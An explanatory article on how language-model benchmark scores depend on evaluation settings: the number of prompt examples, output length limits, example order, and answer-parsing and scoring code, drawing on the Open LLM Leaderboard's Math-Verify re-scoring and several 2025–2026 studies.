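Microsoft's post also compared the models on six other benchmarks, listing the prompts for GPT-4 but not for Ultra. On MATH, Microsoft reported a score of 68.4 for GPT-4 without examples, while Google had measured 52.9 with four examples. Ultra's score of 53.2 is slightly above Google's figure for GPT-4 and 15 points below Microsoft's. The model version and the prompt may both have contributed to the difference between the two GPT-4 scores, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the four examples.

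### How developers report settings now

In 2025, Grandury and colleagues reviewed shot counts for La Leaderboard and found that they still varied widely. The Open LLM Leaderboard used zero to five examples depending on the task. Mistral 7B's developers used a similar range, except for eight examples on GSM8K. Llama 3 and OLMo evaluations were mainly zero-shot, while Gemini's ranged from zero to ten and included the "variable" setting. This short survey covered only a few model families, but it shows that there was no common convention.

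La Leaderboard's own rules set the number of examples by task, and every model receives the same number:

- Tasks with complicated prompts, such as recognizing paraphrases, get three examples, and straightforward question-answering gets two.
- Tasks with self-explanatory prompts, and those that score the probability of a sentence's continuation, get none.
- Multiple-choice tasks generally get one example per option, as described earlier.
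- The examples may take up at most 2,048 tokens, because some models can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

Grandury and colleagues wanted to save computation and to include enough examples for base models to understand a task without helping instruction-tuned models too much. Their rules make scores on the same task comparable across models, but they used judgement to choose between two and three examples. They ran each model on each task only once, so the results cannot show whether a different number of examples would have changed the ranking.

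Recent comparisons of reasoning models often replace shot counts with other settings. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which describes the tests behind the May release table for Gemini 3.5 Flash, does not mention solved examples. Gemini's scores are "pass@1" by default, meaning one attempt per question, and this setting excludes the majority voting that gave Ultra its record in 2023.

The table still mixes settings in other ways. Most scores for rival models come from their developers, using results at the highest reasoning setting where they exist and the best available results otherwise. Gemini runs with default sampling settings unless otherwise noted. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, the table includes only results from one standard harness. For SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, Google ran Gemini in an internal version of its Antigravity harness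 and by default took rivals' scores from their developers. A gap on that row may therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), written in February for Gemini 3 Deep Think, uses "pass@8" for one physics benchmark. Under this rule, a model normally gets credit if any of its eight attempts is correct, which is more lenient than a majority vote. The rule raises scores, but Google DeepMind applied it to every model compared on that benchmark, so none got extra attempts.

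Developers still report shot counts for base models. DeepSeek's table for its V4 models, released in April 2026, has a column for the number of examples, and each entry applies to all three models in the row. DeepSeek could do this more easily than Google could in its tables, because all three models are its own. The largest, V4-Pro-Base, scores 90.1 on MMLU with five examples, which is almost the same as Gemini Ultra's headline score, but Ultra scores 83.7 with five examples.

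## Five models ranked with zero to eight examples

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) found that the ranking of five models changed with the number of examples in the prompt, even though little else varied. Google's comparisons also differed in voting, written reasoning and who ran the tests. Dwivedi and Soni had each model sort the same 200 news articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The prompt contained 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 solved examples and told the model to reply with only the category name.

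The scores are macro-averaged F1. For one class, precision is the share of articles with that predicted label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's articles that received the label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model labels 50 articles as Sports, 45 of them correctly, and the sample contains 58 Sports articles. For that class, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.78 and F1 is 0.83. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the four classes' F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Each cell below gives a model's rank at a given number of examples, with its macro-F1 in brackets.

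| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2 (0.886) | 1 (0.896) | 1 (0.922) | 1 (0.917) | 1 (0.898) | 1 (0.912) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 (0.845) | 3 (0.825) | 2 (0.875) | 2 (0.871) | 2 (0.891) | 2 (0.897) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 (0.525) | 2 (0.865) | 3 (0.866) | 3 (0.842) | 3 (0.835) | 5 (0.553) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 (0.877) | 5 (0.695) | 4 (0.820) | 5 (0.704) | 5 (0.746) | 4 (0.695) |
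| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 (0.907) | 4 (0.757) | 5 (0.635) | 4 (0.715) | 4 (0.785) | 3 (0.781) |

Llama 3.3 70B is first with no examples and last with two. Llama 3.1 8B is last with no examples, second with one, and last again with eight.

### Which changes are larger than chance

Dwivedi and Soni estimated 95% intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 200 articles from the sample with replacement, recomputed the score, repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. The paper reports 13 of the 30 intervals.

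With no examples, the intervals are 0.864 to 0.945 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.842 to 0.925 for Gemini, 0.829 to 0.921 for Scout and 0.797 to 0.888 for GPT-4o-mini. These four intervals all overlap, so the 70B model's first place is uncertain. Only the 8B model, at 0.461 to 0.589, is clearly below the rest.

The 70B model's last place with two examples is much more certain. Its interval is 0.574 to 0.694, while the 8B model's begins at 0.819 and Gemini's at 0.880. The paper gives no interval for Scout or GPT-4o-mini at this setting, but a score of 0.820 on 200 articles has a margin of about 0.05 on each side, so both are well above the 70B model.

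The 8B model's rise from 0.525 to 0.865 with one example is also far too large to be due to chance. Its exact rank is less certain, because it scored only 0.031 below Gemini and 0.040 above GPT-4o-mini.

Dwivedi and Soni also ran permutation tests, which shuffled one model's predictions between two settings to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. The 70B model's losses with two, five and eight examples had p-values below 0.0001, and so did the 8B model's gain with two. The largest gains for Gemini (0.036) and GPT-4o-mini (0.052) could be due to chance, with p-values of 0.23 and 0.12. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

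### A parser fault that the printed code does not explain

The 70B model's row shows results from a corrected version of the parser, the code that extracts a label from each reply. The original parser found no label in a large share of this model's replies.

| Examples | Replies the original parser could not read | F1, original parser | F1, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
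| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

On the original scores, the 70B model would rank fourth with no examples and last in every other column. With five examples, the correction raised its score by 0.53, but the corrected score is still 0.12 below the zero-shot score.

Dwivedi and Soni attribute the fault to wordy replies. Their sample reply describes an article about diplomacy and foreign policy and ends by classifying it as World. They write that the original parser missed this label because a colon and formatting characters came before it.

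The printed code would have detected it, because the code lowercases the reply and the labels and then checks whether any label occurs anywhere in the reply, as "world" does. The explanation would fit a parser that required the whole reply to equal a label.

The sample is also too long. Dwivedi and Soni allowed each reply 20 tokens, and the word "World" would come at about the 24th. The harness would have cut the reply off before the label, so no parser could have recovered it.

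More generally, the printed code could not have produced these figures. For World, Sports and Business, the original parser finds every label that the corrected one finds, so the corrected parser can recover only variants of the fourth label, such as "Science & Technology". With five examples it recovered 148 of the 200 replies. If all 148 had been science labels, at most 51 could have been right, because the sample contains only 51 science articles. Macro-F1 then could not have exceeded about 0.50, but the paper reports 0.785.

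Most likely, the original code required an exact match and the paper prints a different version of it. An exact match would reject "World." because of the full stop, which the corrected parser would allow. This is a guess, and a second run with a longer token limit could also have produced the higher scores. The original scores were probably too low, but readers cannot confirm the corrected ones from the published code.

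Some of the averages also disagree. A model's average macro-F1 over the six settings should equal the average of the four class scores that the paper reports across those settings. Both are 0.905 for Gemini, but they are 0.867 and 0.850 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper lists the 8B model's average as 0.681, but the scores in that model's row average 0.748. The tables may come from different versions of the data, which is another reason not to rely on small gaps.

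Dwivedi and Soni report no parse failures for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, and give no failure rates for the 8B model or Scout. They suspect that, without examples, the 8B model either avoids choosing a label or writes replies that even the corrected parser cannot read. If so, its jump from last to second comes mostly from giving answers in a usable format, and its ability to recognize a business story may have changed very little.

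### The limit on output length

Twenty tokens are enough for a category name, but not if a sentence of explanation comes first. Verma's GSM8K test of Qwen3-8B, mentioned earlier, shows the effect such limits can have. The table adds some intermediate limits and the share of replies that reached each one.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Replies that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
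| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Raising the token limit made almost no difference once nearly every reply could finish. In a companion run, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed 7 of 1,319 answers and corrected none of them. Replies grew only from 290 to 293 tokens on average, so the higher limit added little computation.

An arithmetic solution needs far more text than a news label, so the size of this effect does not carry over to AG News. But a reply can still be cut off there before it reaches the label if the model starts with an explanation. Changing the number of examples can make a model wordier, and under a tight limit more of its replies are then cut off and marked wrong. This may have contributed to the 8B model's low scores with zero and eight examples. Dwivedi and Soni do not report how many replies reached the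 limit. Verma recommends publishing the share of replies that did with every score, and choosing the limit on separate questions by raising it until almost no replies are cut off.

### Possible reasons for the falls

Dwivedi and Soni propose a mechanism for each Llama model but tested none of these mechanisms. They suggest that one or two examples lead the 70B model to deliberate about them, and that five or more make it return to short replies. This is hard to reconcile with their set-up. When prompts had up to three examples, the corrected parser found a label within 20 tokens in every reply, which leaves little room for deliberation.

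They suggest that eight examples overwhelmed the 8B model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. That is unlikely, because Llama 3.1 8B can read about 128,000 tokens and eight news items use a tiny fraction of that. For Scout, which processes each token with only some of its parameters, they suggest that different examples activate different parts of the model.

The paper's wider theory classes models as weak or strong by how well they have learned the task before being given examples. But it classes Scout as weak and GPT-4o-mini as strong, even though Scout has the higher zero-shot score (0.877 versus 0.845).

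Another possible explanation is that models favour the labels they have just seen in the examples. A prompt with one, two or three examples cannot show all four categories, so a model with this bias would do badly at those settings and recover with five or eight, roughly as the 70B model did. Scout's results fit less well, because it scored higher with two examples than with five. Counting how often each model chose each label would test this idea, but the paper reports class scores only as averages over all six settings.

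*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it? (2026)* describes a similar fall in models that take images as well as text. In three of them, which produced no malformed outputs, the first example caused 86% to 100% of the total loss of accuracy. Two others lost almost nothing at first and declined gradually as their outputs became malformed. Scout's largest loss also came with its first example, while the first example accounts for only about 55% of the 70B model's largest loss. Scout may be failing in the same way as the first three models, but the resemblance does not identify a cause.

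### Different examples and different orders

Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed selection of examples, grouped by class, so each column of their table reflects only one of many possible prompts. A different prompt might have changed the scores considerably. In Verma's test of five example orders, described earlier, MMLU accuracy varied by 34 points, and the original order gave the lowest score.

That spread appears unusually large. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points in accuracy, and changing the examples gave 2.3. On MMLU, the standard deviation from changing the order was 1.7 points, compared with 14.5 across Verma's five scores. Verma lists only the accuracy for each order, so it is unclear whether some orders also made answers harder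 to extract.

Li and colleagues also tested AG News, where the order and selection of examples each produced a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Gemini leads GPT-4o-mini by only 0.7 points of F1 with five examples and 1.5 with eight, so another set of examples could easily reverse their ranking. The 70B model's loss of 27 points with two examples is about ten times that standard deviation.

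Adding examples does not always make their order matter less. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL (2026)* compares five random orders of the same worked examples. Scores varied little between orders on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks the variation grew with the number of examples.

### The best number of examples on other tasks

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) compares five small models on natural language inference tasks, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It scores the likelihood a model assigns to each label instead of using a parser, so a wordy reply could not lower a model's score. It repeats each few-shot test with ten random sets of examples.

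The table shows macro-F1 on MNLI, which has three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral.

| Model | No examples | Best setting | Examples at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.799 | 0.809 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.687 | 0.718 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 | 0.686 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.508 | 0.806 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.395 | 0.454 | 1 |

Phi-4-mini moves from fourth place to second, almost level with a model more than twice its size. It did badly with up to five examples, and with a single entailment example its predictions collapsed into one class. That collapse makes the label explanation for the AG News results more plausible, although the task and model are different.

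The order changed less on the other two datasets. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, all five models kept their zero-shot ranks when each used its best setting. On SciTail, a set of science questions, two neighbouring pairs swapped places, but the intervals overlapped for both pairs. The best number of examples also varied by dataset. Phi-4-mini did best with 15 on MNLI, 10 on QNLI and 5 on SciTail.

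A comparison over a wider range of models suggests that rankings can be fairly stable. *SEMBENCH* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters by how well they define words in a particular sense. It compared this ranking with one from Word-in-Context, an established test of word meaning, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With five examples, the correlations for the two English versions of the test were 0.930 and 0.911. Without examples, both were lower but still high, and the drop was larger for the version that also asks a model to write its own example sentence.

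Even when two rankings are highly correlated, the models near the top can be in a different order. In the English results with a correlation of 0.93, Qwen3 14B is second on SemBench and fifth on Word-in-Context. Zubillaga and colleagues compared each ranking with the outside test but did not directly compare the zero-shot and five-shot rankings.

The number of examples can also change which prompting method scores higher on a single model. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method that first writes an outline and then fills it in. With no examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.0% on a set of commonsense questions using ordinary reasoning and 72.4% using outlines. With 4, 8 or 12 examples, it scored higher using outlines.

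### Do examples hurt reasoning models?

The AG News study cannot be used to answer this question because its 20-token limit leaves no room for a chain of reasoning. Evidence from mathematics and science suggests that examples now help strong models little and can make them perform worse, depending on what the examples contain.

*DeepSEA (2026)*, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compares model scores with zero and three examples. Scores on mathematical and scientific reasoning were notably worse with examples, while most models did better at answering questions and writing summaries. The researchers suspect that the examples lowered the reasoning scores because they gave only final answers, which led models to skip their working. They did not repeat the test with worked solutions.

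Cheng and colleagues tested worked solutions, including some written by the strong models Qwen-max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the standard eight examples. In some cases, such as Qwen2.5-72B with six examples on competition mathematics, they also beat the zero-shot score, but usually by little or not at all.

Prompt length may explain part of the harm. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers (2026)*, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when the researchers replaced random examples with ones retrieved from the training data. It returned to about 68.1% when they used fewer retrieved examples to match the original prompt length. They had picked settings where examples already did worse than plain step-by-step prompting, so the fall is not typical.

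Even short, correct examples can reduce a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples and gave each altered input its correct answer. Accuracy still fell substantially in some tests of sentiment, logic and arithmetic, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

Much of this evidence comes from ordinary instruction-tuned models. Li and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which were the most sensitive of their 15 models to the order of examples, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 2.9 points. Testing reasoning models without examples therefore seems a sensible default, and it also removes variation from the choice and order of examples. The evidence is too limited to show that examples generally hurt the largest current reasoning models.

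### The same setting for all, or the best setting for each

A tester can give every model the same number of examples or let each model use the number that works best for it. Using the same number takes little work, is easy to check, and gives no advantage to a developer who searches harder for a good prompt. La Leaderboard gives every model the same number of examples on a given task. Verma recommends also fixing the examples and their order in any comparison.

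But giving every model the same number of examples can still favor some models over others. On AG News, Llama 3.3 70B ranked last with two examples, while Llama 3.1 8B ranked last with none. Giving every model the examples in the same order can also skew the comparison. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them (2021)* reports an early case in which, with the same order of examples, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 88.7% and one with 0.8 billion scored 51.6%.

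The models are much closer when compared by their best AG News scores. Gemini leads with 0.922, followed by Llama 3.3 70B (0.907), GPT-4o-mini (0.897), Scout (0.877) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.866). The gap between first and last is 0.055, compared with 0.382 in the zero-shot column. All five intervals include the range from 0.881 to 0.910, so 200 articles are too few to rank the models reliably.

These best scores are also slightly too high, because Dwivedi and Soni chose them on the test articles themselves. If a model's six settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 0.02, the highest score would exceed the true one by about 0.025 on average. The real excess is probably smaller, because every setting was tested on the same articles, so the errors are partly shared. Dikaios and colleagues also chose their best settings on the evaluation data, but this could hardly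 explain Phi-4-mini's gain of 0.298.

A fair version of the best-setting rule would choose the number of examples on separate development questions and use the test questions only once. Li and colleagues found that about 250 development questions were enough to choose a good order of examples. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders gave over 98% of the accuracy of the best order sampled. But the best order for GSM8K was no better than a random one on MATH, and vice versa, so a tester would have to repeat the search for each dataset.

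The search takes far more computation than using a common setting. With five models, six example counts and 250 development questions, it requires 7,500 replies before the test begins, while testing all five models once on 200 articles requires 1,000. Trying several orders of the examples would multiply the number of search replies again. A developer with more computing power could also try more settings for its own model, so a fair comparison has to give every model the same list of settings and the same number of trials.

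The better rule depends on how people will use the model. A company that plans to sort millions of articles can justify tuning its prompt, so it should compare models at their best settings. Someone who types a request without examples needs the zero-shot scores, including the 8B model's poor one. A public leaderboard serves both groups, so its operators should test every model at the same few settings and publish all the results. If they have room for only one ranking, a common setting announced in advance seems preferable, because outsiders can repeat the test and no developer can choose the setting after seeing the scores.

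## Mathematics answers of 3,751 models scored a second time

The Open LLM Leaderboard gave every model the same examples and the same scoring code, but some of its mathematics scores were still hard to believe. In July 2024 the user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (2024) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72%, or about 36 of 1,324 problems. In *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0*, another user, huu-ontocord, questioned a score of zero for one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. Hugging Face's staff reran the Phi-3 test, got the same number and suggested that the benchmark was hard, but they had used the same code, which would repeat any fault in it.

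The code had faults. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced it with a new library, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the faults and the new results.

### Three places to lose a correct answer

The leaderboard's mathematics test, called MATH-Hard or MATH Lvl 5, contains the 1,324 test problems from MATH with the highest difficulty rating. One of them asks for 11 # 5, where # is an operation on pairs of real numbers. The order of the two numbers does not matter, and combining a number with 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 # 5 is 5. Raising the first number by 1 raises the result by one more than the second number. Each of the 11 steps from 0 # 5 to 11 # 5 therefore adds 6, and the answer is 71.

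The announcement describes the prompt as five-shot, but the leaderboard's documentation, also from Hugging Face, lists four examples. The harness output that a user posted in the thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores* also lists four. The examples showed the model how to end its solution: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."

The old code extracted whatever stood in the place of [ANSWER]. It then used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to convert this text into a symbolic expression, and compared the expression with the reference answer. Hugging Face lists real failures at each stage, including these three:

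| Stage | Input | Old code | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `So it's \frac{1}{9}` | no answer | 1/9 |
| Conversion | `The final answer is $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$. I hope it is correct.` | 0 | the whole equation |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | unequal | equal |

In the first row, the model left out the closing sentence. In the second, it wrote the sentence almost perfectly but received no credit because the old code kept only the 0 from the equation. The third case is debatable, since 0.333333 is not exactly one third and a strict examiner might reject it. The old code made clearer errors in other comparisons, where it treated "k = 1" as different from 1 and could not recognize identical matrices as equal.

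### What the new scores changed

With Math-Verify, models were counted as solving 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The top 20 in mathematics changed greatly, with Nvidia's AceMath models in the first places, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen.

The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and a few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects. Hugging Face attributes this to answers that are often sets or matrices, which the old code handled badly. That is probably only part of the reason, since matrices belong mostly to precalculus. Models also seem to solve the most problems in algebra and prealgebra, so code that misses a fixed share of correct answers would lower their scores most in those subjects. In the harness output from the forum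 thread, AceMath-1.5B scored 54% in algebra and 50% in prealgebra, but only 10% to 30% in the other five subjects.

The overall ranking changed less at the top, where the first four models kept their places. Mathematics was one of six benchmarks in the overall average, so a gain of 12 points on MATH-Hard raised a model's average by 2. That can still move a model up many places, since 2 points would cover about 190 places if the 3,751 models were spread evenly over 40 points. Many models rose by 200 places or more.

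Hugging Face does not break the gains down by stage, or say whether it had the models answer again or scored saved answers. Another checker might have produced much of the improvement. In the *Math-Verify* documentation's comparison of three scorers, the harness's old code gave 8.0%, a checker from the Qwen team gave 12.9% and Math-Verify gave 13.3%. Qwen's checker produced over 90% of the gain that Math-Verify did. The documentation presents Math-Verify as the most accurate of the three, but the scores alone cannot establish this, because accepting wrong answers would also raise a score.

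### Why boxed answers disappeared

`\boxed{}` is a command that draws a box around its contents in LaTeX, the typesetting language used for most mathematical writing. The solutions in the MATH dataset mark the final answer this way, and many developers train their models to do the same. The old code could not extract answers from these boxes. For example, it found no answer when one model wrote `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars`.

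The old code applied the same rule to every model but missed a different share of correct answers in each family, so the old ranking depended partly on how closely a model's usual answer format matched one sentence. A base model with no strong tendency toward a particular format will often copy the closing sentence from the examples. A model trained on many boxed solutions may keep using boxes even after four examples that end with that sentence. DeepSeek's near-tripling means that the old code credited only a little over a third as many of its answers as Math-Verify did. For Qwen, the old code credited less than half as many.

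The leaderboard already included IFEval, a separate test of following explicit instructions, including instructions about format. Although a leaderboard can reasonably reward models for following a format, penalizing format errors again in MATH-Hard made the mathematics score harder to interpret without testing anything new.

One alternative is to state the required format in the prompt. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes a test on the same 1,324 problems in which the model is told to end with a line starting "ANSWER:" and that `\boxed` is not needed. An answer in any other form gets no points. Epoch AI then compares answers with the reference in three ways: by text, with SymPy and with a judge model. It normally plots the judge model's results.

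An explicit instruction can still suit some models better than others. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. In one version, they told the models to put the answer in a box and extracted it from there. In the other, they told the models to end with a line starting "Answer:" and searched for that line.

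| Model | Score with box | Score with "Answer:" line | Correct answers in a box that the "Answer:" rule missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0 | 39.1 | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 60.4 | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 52.9 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 52.8 | 2.7% |

The last column gives the share of all answers on MATH-500 and two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B moves from last place in the first column to first place in the second. Its last place means little, because all four scores in that column lie within 3 points of each other, but its 7.5-point lead in the second column is too large to be due to chance.

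Missed boxes explain only a small part of the larger models' losses. Sang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason worse. They may be partly right, but their "Answer:" rule also required the text to match the reference exactly after some standardization, so some apparent reasoning errors may have been correct answers in a different notation. A later experiment by the same team shows how much notation can lower scores.

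### Identical outputs under different rules

Verma's GSM8K test, described earlier, applied all three extraction rules to the same saved outputs from Qwen3-8B, so the instruction could not have caused the differences in their scores. The last-number rule gave 90.37%, the strict rule, which takes the number after a "####" marker, gave 87.87%, and the loose rule, which often picked up intermediate sums, gave 54.59%.

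The loose rule was to look first for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign near the end, and to take the last number only if none of these appeared. The invented replies below to the problem about Janet's eggs, whose correct answer is 18, show how each rule can fail.

| Reply | Strict rule | Last number | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 9 × 2 = 18` | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| `The answer is 9 eggs times $2, or $18.` | none | 18 | 9 |
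| `#### 18 dollars for 9 eggs` | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Verma inspected the outputs and found that some replies continued past the marker or gave their final value later, so the strict rule missed correct answers. The last-number rule recovered the most answers on these outputs, but it would score a model poorly if the model often mentioned another number after its answer. Verma did not establish which of the three scores was most accurate or test a checker that recognizes equivalent expressions.

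Such a checker matters little for GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers, but it matters a lot for MATH. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a May post from the team behind the Qwen3 format test, compares three scorers on the same outputs. The team had two Qwen3 models answer each MATH-500 problem eight times in reasoning mode. The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, but the models often gave only a boxed answer.

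- Scorer A searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:" and compares the text that follows with the reference, after standardizing some notation.
- Scorer B does the same but looks for a box if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- Scorer C is Math-Verify, which extracts the answer with its own patterns and uses SymPy to test whether it is mathematically equal to the reference.

Qwen3-8B scored 18.55% with A, 78.15% with B and 96.35% with C. Qwen3-14B scored 35.05%, 71.73% and 94.53%. The larger model leads by 16.5 points with A but trails by 6.4 with B and by 1.8 with C, though the gap with C is small enough to be chance.

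Scorer B recovers boxed answers that scorer A missed. Switching from B to C raised the smaller model's MATH-500 score by another 18.2 points, which the post attributes to symbolic comparison. For example, scorer B rejected 0.5 when the reference was 1/2, and 2√2 when it was √8. The models' AIME scores mostly support this explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers, which rarely differ in notation, and switching from B to C added only 1.3 to 3.3 points on those problems. That gain presumably comes from Math-Verify's different extraction patterns, which may also account for a few of the 18.2 points on MATH-500.

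### Gains from training that start too low

The team needed a reliable scorer because it was training Qwen3 models to reason more briefly. The method, CRISP, uses a copy of the model instructed to be concise as the teacher for a copy without that instruction. Training shortened Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 solutions from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The models also began writing answers more plainly, for example `1/2` instead of a formatted fraction, so scorers A and B could recognize more of them.

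| Model | Stage | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C (Math-Verify) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | before training | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | after training | 84.97 | 85.70 | 93.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | change | +66.42 | +7.55 | −3.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | before training | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | after training | 84.17 | 84.55 | 91.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | change | +49.12 | +12.82 | −3.53 |

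Depending on the scorer, the same training appears to be a huge success, a moderate one or slightly harmful. Suppose that a model's true accuracy stays at p, while the share of its correct answers that the scorer recognizes rises from r₁ to r₂. The reported gain is then

p(r₂ − r₁).

With p = 0.96 and a share that rises from 0.81 to 0.89, the gain is 7.7 points, even though the model solves no more problems than before. Qwen3-8B gains about the same amount under scorer B.

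The losses under Math-Verify also come largely from formatting. After training, some replies ended with an "Answer:" line and no box. By default, Math-Verify can parse such a line only if the answer is a number or a simple arithmetic expression, so it missed words, letters and many expressions without LaTeX markers. When the team added a second pass that put the text after "Answer:" into a box, the trained models gained 3.23 and 5.47 points, while the models before training gained at most 0.73. With the second pass, training lowers Qwen3-8B's score slightly and raises Qwen3-14B's by between 1 and 2 points.

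These corrections weaken a published claim. In March 2026, Sang, Xu and colleagues reported in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* that the method improved the two models' MATH-500 accuracy by 9 to 16 points. They explained the gain by arguing that much of what reasoning models write is harmful, because each unnecessary token adds errors. But on the project's model page, pb09204048's *CRISP*, which uses a scorer that accepts both formats, Qwen3-8B scores 95.7% before and after training, and Qwen3-14B rises from 93.0% to 95.2% or 96.3%, depending on the teacher's instruction. This leaves little gain to explain for these two models. A third model, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, still gains 8.5 to 10.8 points, but asking the untrained model to be concise gains 8.4 to 9.5. The main result, that the models can answer with far fewer tokens, does not depend on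 the scorer.

Other training studies may have similar problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. In most of the papers, the model's score before training was well below the one found by its developer or in an independent test. In several, the trained model still scored below that better-measured starting score.

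Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, a paper that reported large MATH-500 gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B even from meaningless rewards. Random rewards added 21.4 points, rewards for format alone added 16.4 and rewards for correct answers added 28.8. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, had measured 64.3% for the same model. Measured from 64.3%, the gains shrink to about 6 points for random rewards, 1 for format and 14 for correct answers. The format gain nearly disappears, as one would expect if the starting model's main problem had been the format of its answers.

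But this calculation compares scores from two different test set-ups. A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the LessWrong version of the analysis, objected that a better set-up might raise every score by the same 15 points and leave the gains unchanged. One of the writers agreed that re-testing all the models would be ideal, but as far as they knew the papers had not released the trained models. The CRISP results show that correcting the scoring can raise scores very unevenly. Replacing scorer A with Math-Verify raised Qwen3-8B's score by 77.8 points before training and by 8.0 after it. Whether the same applies to *Spurious Rewards* is unknown, so its gains are uncertain but not shown to be false.

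Scoring code is only one possible cause of a low starting score. Chandak and colleagues also list sampling settings, limits on output length and missing examples in the prompt. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model prompted with a few solved examples, which are easy to add. This seems right for a claim about reasoning. The same doubt applies to ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025) attributes most of the gains in mathematics from such fine-tuning to learning the format.

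### The errors that Math-Verify makes

According to the *Math-Verify* documentation, the tool extracts an answer, converts it to a SymPy expression and compares it with the reference. The old code followed the same three stages, so Math-Verify can fail in the same places, though less often.

Nearly all of Math-Verify's known errors are rejections of correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested it and two other rule-based checkers against labels from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. For all three checkers, more than 99% of accepted answers were correct, but the share of correct answers they accepted fell as low as 78% on the hardest of four mathematics datasets. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers.

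Recall also varied with the model, which affects a ranking more. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 for two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, well below its recall for weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving more complicated problems, whose answers are harder to match by rule. With a recall of 0.92, a model that solves 90% of problems scores about 83%. Math-Verify may therefore understate the lead of the best models, although its errors are far smaller than those of the code it replaced.

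Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and likewise concluded that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

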